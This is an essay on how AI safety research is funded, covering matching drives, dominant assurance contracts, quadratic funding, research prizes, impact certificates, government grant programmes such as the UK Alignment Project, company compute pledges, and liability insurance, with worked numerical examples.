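A grantmaker can tell a donor which projects are good, but the donor may still prefer that somebody else pay for them. Matching, assurance contracts and quadratic funding are meant to weaken that preference by changing what a gift achieves. Prizes and other payments for results address a different problem, the difficulty of judging research before anyone has done it. AI safety funders have tried most of these ideas, usually with small sums.

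### Matching

In a matching drive, a backer promises to add a dollar for every dollar that others give, up to a cap. If the backer would otherwise have kept the money, each matched dollar from a donor funds two dollars of research. In the earlier example of a dollar that produces $10 of benefit, such a match lowers the weight a donor must put on a stranger's gain from a tenth to a twentieth.

The Singularity Institute regularly held matching drives. Donors completed a $100,000 challenge at the end of February 2010 (MIRI, *2010 Singularity Research Challenge Fulfilled!*, 2010). That December, Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000 in gifts made by 20 January 2011 (MIRI, *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, 2010), and donors gave the full amount. The institute announced another $125,000 match for that summer, backed by Evans, Zvi Mowshowitz and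 others (Singularity Institute, 2011). In 2012, donors gave $150,000 by 29 July, which the match doubled to $300,000 (MIRI, 2012).

These totals do not show how much of the money donors gave because of the match. The Tallinn-Evans drive also ended around the time the institute's staff told Holden Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding.

### What matching did in an experiment

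The best evidence on matching comes from a charity unrelated to AI. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) reports an experiment with an American civil-liberties organisation that wrote to 50,083 previous donors in August 2005. Two thirds of them, chosen at random, received a letter in which a fellow member offered to match their gifts. Karlan and List also varied the match ratio, the maximum the member would match and the example gift in the letter.

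| Offer in the letter | Letters sent | Share of people who gave | Gifts per letter, before the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 16,687 | 1.8% | $0.81 |
| $1 for each $1 | 11,133 | 2.1% | $0.94 |
| $2 for each $1 | 11,134 | 2.3% | $1.03 |
| $3 for each $1 | 11,129 | 2.3% | $0.94 |

Overall, the match offers raised the amount given per letter by 19 percent. More people gave, and the average gift hardly changed. The cap, the example amount and the match ratio made no clear difference. The result for the ratio is odd if donors care about price, because getting a dollar to the charity costs a donor 50 cents under a one-to-one match but only 25 cents under a three-to-one match. Karlan and List suggest other reasons why a match might work. It may reassure people that the charity is sound or that it needs the money now, and people may get more enjoyment from giving when they know someone else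 has given.

The experiment looks less encouraging for backers. People who were offered a match gave $32,294, but would have given about $27,200 at the control group's rate. The match therefore brought in about $5,100 extra, while the backers' share came to roughly $64,600. Even the one-to-one offer cost about $10,400 and brought in only about $1,400 extra. The match was a poor deal for any backer who would not have been happy simply to donate the $64,600.

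The result also may not carry over to other donors. The charity was liberal, but the gain came from states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, where revenue per letter rose by 55 percent. It hardly changed in the other states. In *Small matches and charitable giving*, Karlan, List and Shafir (2011) tested matching again on nearly 20,000 previous donors to a charity and found only weak evidence that it worked. Active supporters tended to respond well, while the offer either had no effect on lapsed donors or discouraged them. Over the full sample, the match increased giving only after its deadline had passed. Safety donors may resemble the active supporters, but nobody has run a comparable experiment on them.

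### Would the backer have given anyway?

Karlan and List note that donors may see a match as a marketing trick because they suspect the backer would give the matching money anyway. If the donors are right, a $1,000 gift adds only $1,000 to the charity's funds, rather than the advertised $2,000.

Even when the backer really does withhold unmatched money, the money goes somewhere. Suppose a dollar given to the charity does 1 unit of good, and the backer's next-best use for a dollar does *q* units. A one-to-one match moves one of the backer's dollars from that other use to the charity, so a donor's dollar achieves

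1 + (1 − *q*) = 2 − *q*.

An employer that matches its staff's gifts, as Anthropic has done, might otherwise have kept the money, so *q* could be close to 0, and the match would then nearly double what the donor's dollar achieves. If the backer would have funded another safety project 80 percent as good as the charity, the donor's dollar achieves as much as $1.20 given without a match. If the other project is better than the charity, the match makes the gift less valuable than an unmatched one.

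The Survival and Flourishing Fund's pledges are probably closer to the second case. *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* describes them as another way of structuring money that applicants might have received as an ordinary grant. The funders behind a pledge spend most of their grant money on similar causes, so a donor who trusts their judgment should expect a *q* near 1. The fund says it wants the pledges to attract more donors to the causes it supports, and wants to defer to those donors to some extent on how much each organisation should receive. Neither aim depends on doubling anyone's gift. Even when *q* is 1, a match defers to donors because the backer's money follows their choices.

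MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser was the largest test of matching. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered $1.6 million, which MIRI (2025) stated it would receive only to the extent that other donations matched it. Donors had given about $515,000 by Christmas Eve. They gave another $1.29 million in the last week of the year, including $582,000 on the final day, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). That secured the whole match and brought the total to $3.4 million from about 350 donors, short of MIRI's $6 million goal.

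The match and the tax deadline could both explain the December rush of donations to MIRI. MIRI describes donors rallying to secure the match, but 31 December is also the last day on which Americans can deduct a gift from that year's taxes, and charities without a match see a rush then too. In early 2026 an anonymous donor gave MIRI $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, together eight times the match. Neither gift had announced matching terms, and December donors could not have known about them. Donors can learn from a match what one backer will do, but they still have to guess what all the others will do.

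Some matching pledges add a threshold. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds models of competition between AI developers, could receive a one-to-one match of up to $26,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but only if it first raised $10,000 from others. The first $100 donated therefore brings in no matching money unless later donations reach the threshold, and the last $100 needed to reach it triggers a $10,000 match.

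### Assurance contracts

In an assurance contract, the organiser announces a funding target and collects the pledged money only if total pledges reach it. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, uses the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood to separate two reasons for not contributing. Some people hope to free-ride, while others expect the dike to end up too low and their work to be wasted. An assurance contract removes the second worry. If the target requires everyone to contribute, it also rules out free-riding, because the project fails if anyone holds back. But the contract can still fail if signing up takes even a little trouble, because people who expect the project to fail won't sign up.

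Tabarrok's remedy, the dominant assurance contract, pays people who pledged if the fundraising drive fails. Suppose ten people each value a $100 good at $15. The organiser asks each of them for $10, requires all ten pledges, and promises to return $11 to everyone who pledged if the drive falls short. Someone who pledges gains $5 if the other nine also pledge and $1 if any of them doesn't, while someone who doesn't pledge gains nothing.

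| | The other nine all pledge | At least one of the others does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges | $5 | $1 |
| Does not pledge | $0 | $0 |

Pledging is better in both columns, whatever a person believes the neighbours will do. Game theorists call such a choice dominant, which is where the contract gets its name. If everybody reasons this way, all ten pledge and the organiser pays no bonus. The organiser can lose at most $9, when nine people pledge and the tenth does not.

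The argument depends on the organiser needing all ten people to pledge. Suppose the organiser needs only eight and asks each for $12.50. Someone who expects eight others to pledge now gets $15 by staying out and $2.50 by joining. Tabarrok shows that the stable outcomes are those in which exactly eight people pledge and the other two free-ride. The good still gets built, but there are 45 possible groups of eight, and the contract doesn't determine which group will pay. Pessimism still does no harm, because someone who expects the drive to fail wants to pledge and collect the bonus.

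The guarantee also depends on the organiser knowing what the good is worth to people, and it disappears when Tabarrok makes valuations private. In one of his examples, valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a profit-seeking organiser does best by setting a target of about half the group. The drive then succeeds only about half the time, even though the good costs nothing to produce.

### Refund bonuses in the laboratory and outside it

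*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested the idea on 280 students at Purdue University. Groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student knew what the project was worth to them, a random amount between 20 and 100, but not what it was worth to the others. They could all watch the total grow. Some drives offered no bonus. Others, if they failed, paid a 20 percent bonus, either on every pledge or only on pledges made in the first minute.

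| Bonus if the drive fails | Drives that reached the target | Average shortfall when they failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 |
| 20% on all pledges | 60.5% | 29 |
| 20% on early pledges | 67.0% | 50 |

The difference between the two kinds of bonus could be due to chance, but both clearly worked better than no bonus. In failed drives without a bonus, 22 percent of the students pledged nothing, compared with 8 percent in failed drives that offered one. Restricting the bonus to early pledges also lowered its average cost across all drives, including successful ones, from about 21 experimental dollars per drive to about 13.

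Still, a third of the drives failed under the best rule, although every project's value to the group was at least one and a half times its cost. Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, notes on a talk by Tabarrok, likewise says organisers have to pay the bonus in about 33 percent of cases, although in theory they never would. Drives also succeeded less often as students gained experience, because more of them waited until the final seconds to see whether others would pay.

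A more recent experiment applied the refund bonus to sales that go through only if enough owners agree, as when a developer needs several adjoining plots. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports that by the second half of the sessions, groups with the bonus reached the required number of sales nearly twice as often as groups without it. Tabarrok concludes in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that refund bonuses work, but he invented them and helped run the tests, so results from an independent team would be useful.

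Few dominant assurance contracts are recorded outside the laboratory. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)*, a 2023 post by someone who wanted to build a platform for such contracts, lists four earlier attempts. One raised $300 from 20 people for the Center for Election Science. Another, to pay for a book review, got nine of the ten pledges it needed. A play-money drive for a website's dark mode missed its target, though the site added the feature anyway. A drive to raise $700 for house dinners opened with broken payment links and also failed. The author then used a dominant assurance contract to raise $629 for a month's work on the platform, which opened in November 2023.

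The post attributes the rarity of these contracts mostly to people who produce public goods never having heard of them. That may be part of the reason, but the post also mentions obstacles that publicity would not remove. Organisers don't know what people would pay, donors may mistake the bonus for a scam, and organisers have to put up money that they would lose if the drive failed. Cason and colleagues also expect some fundraisers to be reluctant to risk their own capital. With a 20 percent bonus, a small safety group trying to raise $300,000 could lose almost $60,000 by narrowly missing its target, just when it could least afford to. A rich supporter could guarantee the bonus instead. But a supporter willing to risk $60,000 might prefer to donate it, which would leave the group only $240,000 to raise.

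The bonus might also help donors who can't judge quality. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, argue that organisers of strong projects are more willing to offer one because they are less likely to have to pay it, so donors can learn something about quality from the offer. For safety research, the offer is mainly evidence that the organiser expects to reach the target, and a famous researcher with a bad idea could offer a bonus with little risk of having to pay it.

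Conditional commitment has been used a few times in AI safety. Spartacus.app, a platform where people commit to act together once enough others have joined, claims successful pilots with AI safety organisations in a job advertisement in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*, but gives no figures. Conditional commitment may suit this field badly because a handful of rich funders supply most of its money, and they can talk to each other or compare plans on Lightcone Commons without needing a contract. It would fit better where thousands of people each have a little to give and the project has a definite cost, such as a year's salary for one researcher.

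### Quadratic funding

Someone using an assurance contract has to know which project to fund and what it costs. Tabarrok's 1998 paper sets aside the question of how much of a public good people want. *Two Novel Mechanisms for Funding and Discovering Public Goods*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2021, pairs his contracts with a proposal that takes up this question, the summary crediting it to Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. In quadratic funding, many people make gifts and an outside pool tops them up. A project that receives gifts *c*₁, *c*₂, … *c*ₙ ends up with

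*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)².

A hundred gifts of $1 produce (100 × 1)² = $10,000, of which the pool pays $9,900. One gift of $100 produces $100, and the pool pays nothing. Four gifts of $25 produce $400.

The square roots make up for the benefit that each giver ignores. Write *R* for the sum of the roots. When person *i* gives slightly more, the project's money rises by *R*/√*cᵢ* for each extra dollar. With a hundred equal givers, that is $100 per dollar. Let *vᵢ* be what one more dollar of project funding is worth to that person. A selfish person who takes the other gifts as fixed keeps giving until the last dollar returns exactly a dollar, so

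*vᵢ* × *R*/√*cᵢ* = 1, or √*cᵢ* = *vᵢR*.

Adding this up over everyone gives *R* = *R* × (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ), so the *v*s must sum to 1, which is Samuelson's condition for the efficient amount of a public good. Selfish givers reach it without being asked what the project is worth to them. The derivation leaves out whoever pays for the matching pool.

In practice, matching pools are too small to pay the full subsidies, so the organiser scales them all down by the same proportion. If one project receives a hundred gifts of $1 and another receives four gifts of $25, the formula requires $10,200 in subsidies. A pool of $5,000 covers only 49 percent of each subsidy, which leaves the first project with about $4,953 and the second with about $247, including the gifts. A further gift to either project reduces the other's subsidy, so gifts work partly as votes on how to divide a fixed sum.

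The formula is easy to cheat. A person with $100 who opens a hundred accounts can give $1 from each and collect $10,000 for their own project. People can get a similar result under their real identities by coordinating their gifts. Suppose ten organisers have $100 each. If each gives it all to their own project, every project gets $100. If they agree to give $10 to each of the ten projects, every project gets (10 × √10)² = $1,000, although nobody has spent more or changed their mind about what the projects are worth.

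Organisers of quadratic funding can combat false accounts by checking identities. Collusion between donors is harder to detect, and Buterin has suggested reducing the subsidy when the same people keep giving to the same projects. This would also penalise honest donors who happen to agree. That could easily happen in AI safety, where donors often know each other, read the same forums and support the same few organisations.

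Gitcoin, a platform for funding open-source software, has run quadratic funding rounds since 2019. In 2024, Manifund ran EA Community Choice, a $200,000 quadratic round for projects serving the effective altruism community, some of them concerned with AI safety. Manifund gave participants between $100 and $800 each to direct to projects, and divided $100,000 of matching money according to their choices. Because participants were directing money they had been given, the round could show which projects they valued, but not whether a quadratic subsidy would persuade people to stop free-riding and spend their own money.

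The method also assumes that the people who benefit from a project recognise its value. A newsletter with a thousand grateful readers will do well, but a proof that only forty specialists can follow will receive matching funds as if it benefited only those forty, even if it benefits everyone.

### Prizes for alignment research

A funder who pays for results can judge the research after it is done. In late 2017 Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano offered $5,000 for published work on alignment. *Announcement* reports that they received over 40 entries in two months and raised the total to $15,000 for six winners. The prize ran for four rounds, and later contests had much more money.

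| Contest | Prize money offered | Prize money awarded |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round, 2017 | $5,000 | $15,000 to six entries |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | $5,000 to $50,000 for each good proposal | $274,000 to 56 of 197 proposals |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | $250,000 | $55,000 to 11 entries |
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | $250,000 | $250,000 to eight entries |

In its contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, asked for ways to train an AI to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. The judges tried to think of a case in which each proposal would fail, which they could do on paper and within weeks. No proposal earned more than $20,000, and the problem remained unsolved, but the center bought many ideas from people it might never have thought of hiring.

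Prizes favour people who have savings or a salary, because the money comes only after the work is done and only if the judges like it. The first AI Alignment Prize averaged at most $375 for each of its 40 entries, so someone who spent two weeks on an entry could expect less than $5 an hour. The largest award in that round, $5,000, went to Scott Garrabrant, whom MIRI already employed. One of the SafeBench winners was Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that Open Philanthropy had already funded. Both may have deserved their prizes, but the prizes probably didn't cause the work. Matching raises the same doubt when the backer would have given anyway.

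Judges can also pay for a result before its value is clear. The Inverse Scaling Prize rewarded people who found tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, since such tasks might warn of trouble in future systems. Researchers at Google then tried the eleven winning tasks on a model trained with about five times as much computation. Only four tasks still showed the pattern, and on six, performance had started to improve again. The winners had reported their findings accurately, but within months those findings seemed less useful as warnings.

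### Impact certificates

An impact certificate is meant to give researchers money up front when donors pay only for results. The researcher sells an investor the credit for a planned project. If the project turns out well, a donor who cares about the result buys the certificate from the investor. Investors who are good at spotting promising research make money, and donors don't have to predict which projects will succeed.

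Suppose a project costs $30,000 and has a 20 percent chance of success, and a donor would pay $200,000 for a success. The certificate is worth 0.2 × $200,000 = $40,000 on average, so an investor can pay the researcher's costs and expect to gain $10,000. This assumes that the donor will be able to recognise a success and will still be there to pay for it. If *r* is the chance of the first and *b* the chance of the second, the investor breaks even when

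0.2 × *r* × *b* × $200,000 = $30,000,

that is, when *r* × *b* is 0.75. With *b* at 90 percent, the donor must recognise at least 83 percent of successes. If the donor recognises only 60 percent of them, the certificate is worth $21,600 and nobody should pay $30,000 for it.

The trials so far have been small. In 2015 Christiano and Katja Grace bought certificates for finished projects, with a budget of around $1,000 a month. Manifund and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, organised a fuller test in 2023, in which investors funded forecasting projects and Alexander set aside $20,000 to buy the results. Manifund also let authors entering Open Philanthropy's $225,000 essay contest on AI sell investors a share of any winnings. In both Manifund trials, investors knew in advance who would pay and roughly how much, so *b* was close to 1. Buyers can also inspect an essay or a forecasting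 website, which makes *r* fairly high. The two trials therefore provide little evidence about research whose benefit is preventing a disaster.

For that kind of research, *r* may be very low. If the world gets through the arrival of powerful AI safely, donors will find it hard to tell whether a particular method made the difference or the danger was never as great as people feared. If things go badly, there may be no donors left. Buyers can instead look at whether developers adopted a method or other researchers built on it. Investors will then fund whatever is likely to be adopted. That is probably better than funding whatever sounds good in an application, but buyers would have had no basis for pricing MIRI's undisclosed research.

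Waiting for better evidence is expensive because an investor who wants a 10 percent annual return will pay only about $77,000 today for a guaranteed $200,000 in ten years. Donors may also fail to pay what they promised, as happened to grantees of the FTX Future Fund. A donor can protect investors from this risk of bankruptcy by putting the money in escrow, but then it can't fund anything else in the meantime.

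Certificates have another defect when projects can do harm. An investor can lose no more than the purchase price, because a certificate's price can't fall below zero. A $30,000 project with a 20 percent chance of doing a great deal of good and a 30 percent chance of making a catastrophe more likely therefore looks just as attractive to an investor as the harmless project in the example above. Buyers can correct this by refusing to pay for any project that looked reckless at the start, even if it turned out well. But they would then have to judge the project by what was known before the work began, which is the job they hoped to leave to investors.

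Certificates also don't remove the temptation to free-ride. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem* points out that everyone can use the research once it exists, so only altruism gives anyone a reason to buy the certificate. A selfish donor would let the investor go bankrupt. Investors who foresee this won't pay the researcher unless a buyer with money has already committed to buying the certificate.

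## Governments and AI companies as payers, from 2023

Contributions through matches, prizes and certificates are voluntary. A government can instead tax everyone within its borders who benefits from safety research and spend the proceeds on it. This is the textbook answer to free-riding, but people in other countries also benefit from published research, and the government can't tax them.

In the earlier example, a dollar of research produces $10 of benefit. If one country's residents receive 3 percent of that, they get back 30 cents, so a government that counts only its own residents pays nothing. If they receive a quarter, their government would pay but, like the donors in that example, would stop too early, once the next dollar produces only $4 of benefit. No world government can tax countries to fund the remaining research.

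Countries that would lose money by funding research alone can gain by sharing the cost. Suppose three countries each receive 4 percent of the benefit, and a country that pays alone gets back 40 cents per dollar. If they split every dollar three ways, each pays 33 cents and gets 40, though each would still rather have the others pay. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), accepted that no country can deal with these challenges alone and said AI would be a central focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

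### What a government gets at home

Governments have spent more than this arithmetic implies, partly because their own countries receive some of the benefits. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests new models and advises ministers on what the models can do. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and that of its American counterpart at $10 million. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury presented the money as part of a package to protect the country and give investors the confidence to build there.

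Testing gives a government expertise and early warning that it can keep to itself, as a developer can with unpublished know-how. Published alignment research gives the government that funds it less of an advantage over others, and governments have spent less on it. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme on the safety of machine-learning systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Canada committed C$50 million over five years to its own safety institute in 2024.

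The UK institute's first grant scheme supported 20 projects on risks to systems such as financial markets and energy grids. It followed this in March 2025 with a £5 million Challenge Fund, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Under the terms in the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world can apply for £50,000 to £200,000. Applicants must propose research that would not happen without the money. This requirement is meant to prevent crowding out, but applicants can't easily know what other funders would have done, and they have good reason to claim that nobody else would pay. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on their milestones. This protects taxpayers, but it suits a university with reserves better than a new group that needs the grant to hire its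 first researcher.

### The Alignment Project

The institute launched its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with over £15 million. Several governments, companies and foundations share the cost, including Canadian and Australian public bodies, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI. The total had passed £27 million by the time the first awards were announced in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

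The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It judged each one on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability and whether anyone could act on the results, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals and chose 60. The successful teams came from eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* from DSIT, the British science ministry.

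The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist, so staff would have had to review some 160 applications per working day. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to improve its proposal with a research sponsor from the institute. This probably produces better proposals, and it helps economists or mathematicians who are new to alignment. It also gives the institute a large say in what the researchers do.

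Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Some recipients also got computing credits and regular help from the institute's researchers. One award went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which aims to build an AI that judges hypotheses but has no goals of its own. Another went to Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues, economists who study how rules and information shape behaviour.

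In February 2026 both the AI Security Institute and the ministry promised that a second round would open that summer. By August the institute's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expected to run other academic grant schemes. Any researcher who had turned down other work to prepare for the second round would have lost out. Tax revenue is a steadier source of money than a cryptocurrency exchange, but a government may still not run a programme it has announced.

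Grants of this size are also too small for some kinds of work. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on their importance and on whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on progress. They included securing the hardware and software supply chain, protecting the keys that guard a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and drawing out the information stored in models. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas need larger programmes lasting several years, which few private donors could pay for alone. The survey is a rough guide at best, because only 53 of the 515 people invited took part and some of the highest scores rest on three or four ratings.

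### A public funder that stopped early

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British agency that pays for risky research, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes its original aim as showing that the most capable AI could deliver economic value in businesses where failure is dangerous. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists £18 million for a single team to do the machine-learning part. ARIA cancelled that part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's director said he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. He expected developers to produce many of the necessary abilities anyway, because the last four or five frontier models had improved so fast.

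ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, under its new director, Nora Ammann, moved towards cybersecurity and mathematical tools for checking that a system behaves as intended. ARIA left existing contracts for the first strand of research unchanged. It now accepts applications to the programme at any time, reviews them every quarter, and warns that it may make no awards in some quarters.

The funder gave up a planned £18 million because it expected developers to do the work, which few funders do. If the forecast was right, the decision was sound, because the money would have had little counterfactual effect. Developers already have a commercial reason to pay for abilities they can sell. The drawback is that developers will then own those abilities and decide who can use them and at what price.

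National funders also face pressure to keep their money at home. Amin and Wichers, in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, criticised ARIA for giving more than £50 million to American technology companies and venture capital projects. Their complaint covers the agency's spending in general, including nearly £9 million for energy-efficient AI. ARIA replied that over 80 percent of its funding goes to teams based in the UK and that its contracts bring the benefits of foreign work back to Britain. For research that only one team in the world needs to get right, a preference for local teams could be a serious mistake, because the best team may be elsewhere. But politicians will find it hard to explain to voters why they are paying foreign teams for research that mostly benefits people in other countries.

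### How much safety a company would choose to buy

Companies pay for some safety work voluntarily. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much of it a company that cares only about profit would buy. The paper is purely theoretical, with no data on actual spending. It covers everyday failures such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice, but not catastrophes.

In the model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but if it gives bad advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. Events happen in this order:

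1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and prices follow from the total.

An agency's cost per sale is

*a* + *b*/*S*^β,

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained chatbot, *b* is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, *S* is the amount of safety training behind the chatbot, and β measures how quickly more training shrinks the penalty. The provider's training counts towards every agency's *S*, but it helps less than an agency's own because it is less specific to travel. Each agency tops up its training until

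*S* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the cost of a unit of the agency's training and *A* is how much its profit falls when its cost per sale rises. If the provider has already gone beyond that level, the agency adds nothing.

Competition makes *A* larger than it would be for the industry as a whole. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it takes customers from its rivals, which is a gain for the agency but not for the industry. The next table applies Tsoy's formulas to five agencies with β equal to 1, holding the provider's training fixed at a level where the agencies still add some of their own. A similarity of 0 would mean that customers see the agencies' products as unrelated, and 1 would mean that they see them as identical.

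| Similarity of the agencies' products | Safety training, compared with the level that maximises industry profit | Compared with the level that maximises profit plus customers' gains from trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% more | 13% less |
| 0.5 | 53% more | 3% less |
| 0.8 | 91% more | 9% more |

"Too much" safety here means too much for shareholders. The last column counts what customers gain from their purchases but not the harm that accidents do to them. A benchmark that included this harm would require more training.

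The provider, by contrast, earns from safety only through fees. It has already paid for its training when it negotiates those fees, so each agency can keep part of the gain. Suppose the provider gets half of that gain through flat subscription fees, and the value of its training to an agency grows with the square root of the amount. It then does only a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry, as long as the agencies still add their own. The agencies would collectively be better off paying it to do more, but they negotiate separately and don't reach such a deal.

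In this case the customers get equally safe chatbots either way, because every agency adds enough training to reach the same level. But five agencies each pay for training that the provider could have done once. If the provider does so much that the agencies add nothing, its decision alone determines how safe the chatbots are, and under Tsoy's formulas they can be more or less safe than is best for the industry.

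In this model, a minimum safety standard never lowers the total amount of safety training, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy contrasts this with earlier work by Laufer and colleagues, who assumed a different cost of safety and found that weak regulation can backfire. The disagreement is a good reason not to base policy on either model alone. Tsoy assumes that agencies are identical, there is only one provider, enforcement is perfect, and extra safety training doesn't make a chatbot less useful. The model also assumes that the provider's reputation doesn't suffer when a chatbot misbehaves. That seems doubtful for companies as well known as OpenAI, although Tsoy finds similar results when the provider is liable for accidents.

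The incentive also depends on customers being able to leave. A traveller who gets bad advice can use another agency next time, but the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have been customers of the company whose model made it possible.

### What companies have promised and given

In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded. Part of the money came from philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. That December OpenAI, with Schmidt's support, offered another $10 million for work on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

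OpenAI made its largest promise to its own staff. In July 2023 it pledged 20 percent of the compute (computing power) it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on what it called superalignment. The team broke up in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get enough compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and had never come close to providing 20 percent.

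The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because 20 percent of the compute secured by one date is a fixed amount. If a company's compute doubles every six months, that amount is 5 percent of the total after one year and 1.25 percent after two. The phrase "over four years" also leaves unclear whether the team should have had that amount every year or only once. A pledge that outsiders could check would need to state the share, the period and who measures the compute.

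Since then companies have often given compute or credits instead of money. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines offered grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service, for safety research on models with public weights (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). In October the chip maker Nvidia promised $250 million of computing over five years for safety research in the UK but had not yet decided how to divide it among laboratories, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million in model credits for a British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats.

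Computing credits are difficult to compare with cash. Suppose a company gives a researcher credits with a list price of $50,000. They cost the company $15,000 to supply because some of its chips would have stood idle, and the researcher, if given cash, would have spent only $20,000 on them. The company then provides $20,000 worth of help for $15,000, but that help is less than half the announced amount. If chips are scarce and the company could have sold the same capacity at full price, the credits cost it $50,000. Researchers also can't pay salaries with credits, so a laboratory may have to raise money elsewhere before it can use them.

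### Liability and compulsory insurance

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. But a court cannot collect more than the company owns, so damage beyond that amount gives the company no further reason to take care. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a $2 billion research programme would halve that chance.

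| Who decides | Loss it would bear in a disaster | Expected saving from the research | Worth $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $1 trillion | $5 billion | Yes |
| The developer, under liability alone | $100 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| The developer, if the law makes it insure for $300 billion | $300 billion | $1.5 billion, through a lower premium | No |
| One insurer covering five such developers, all of which use the results | $300 billion for each | $7.5 billion | Yes |

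Compulsory insurance alone triples the developer's incentive but still leaves it too small. In the last row, the incentive is large enough because the same insurer covers all five developers. When research at one developer makes the other four safer, the insurer expects fewer claims from all five.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes a law requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies tend to exclude. The law would encourage them to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. They could not use an insurer owned by a single developer, since that developer would still bear the risk. Besides paying for research, the insurer could inspect its members, refuse cover to reckless ones and charge safer ones less. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without government intervention.

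Insurance can also increase risk, because an insured party has less reason to avoid an accident that somebody else will pay for. Economists call this moral hazard. The $1.5 billion saving in the table exists only if the insurer can see how careful the developer is and adjusts the premium to match. Trout acknowledges that some insurers have failed at this, some by charging too little to win market share and some by encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information. A single insurer has no rivals to undercut, but it has few past disasters on which to base its prices.

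Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the research. The proposal seems strongest for large accidents that leave courts and insurers able to operate, since nobody could file a claim after human extinction. In the example, $700 billion of the damage still falls on people outside the scheme.

### Who gives up compute

Governments could also make developers reserve part of their compute for safety research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers, and Bengio and colleagues asked in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether the chips a developer moves into safety research should come from customers or from capability research, which aims to make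 models more powerful.

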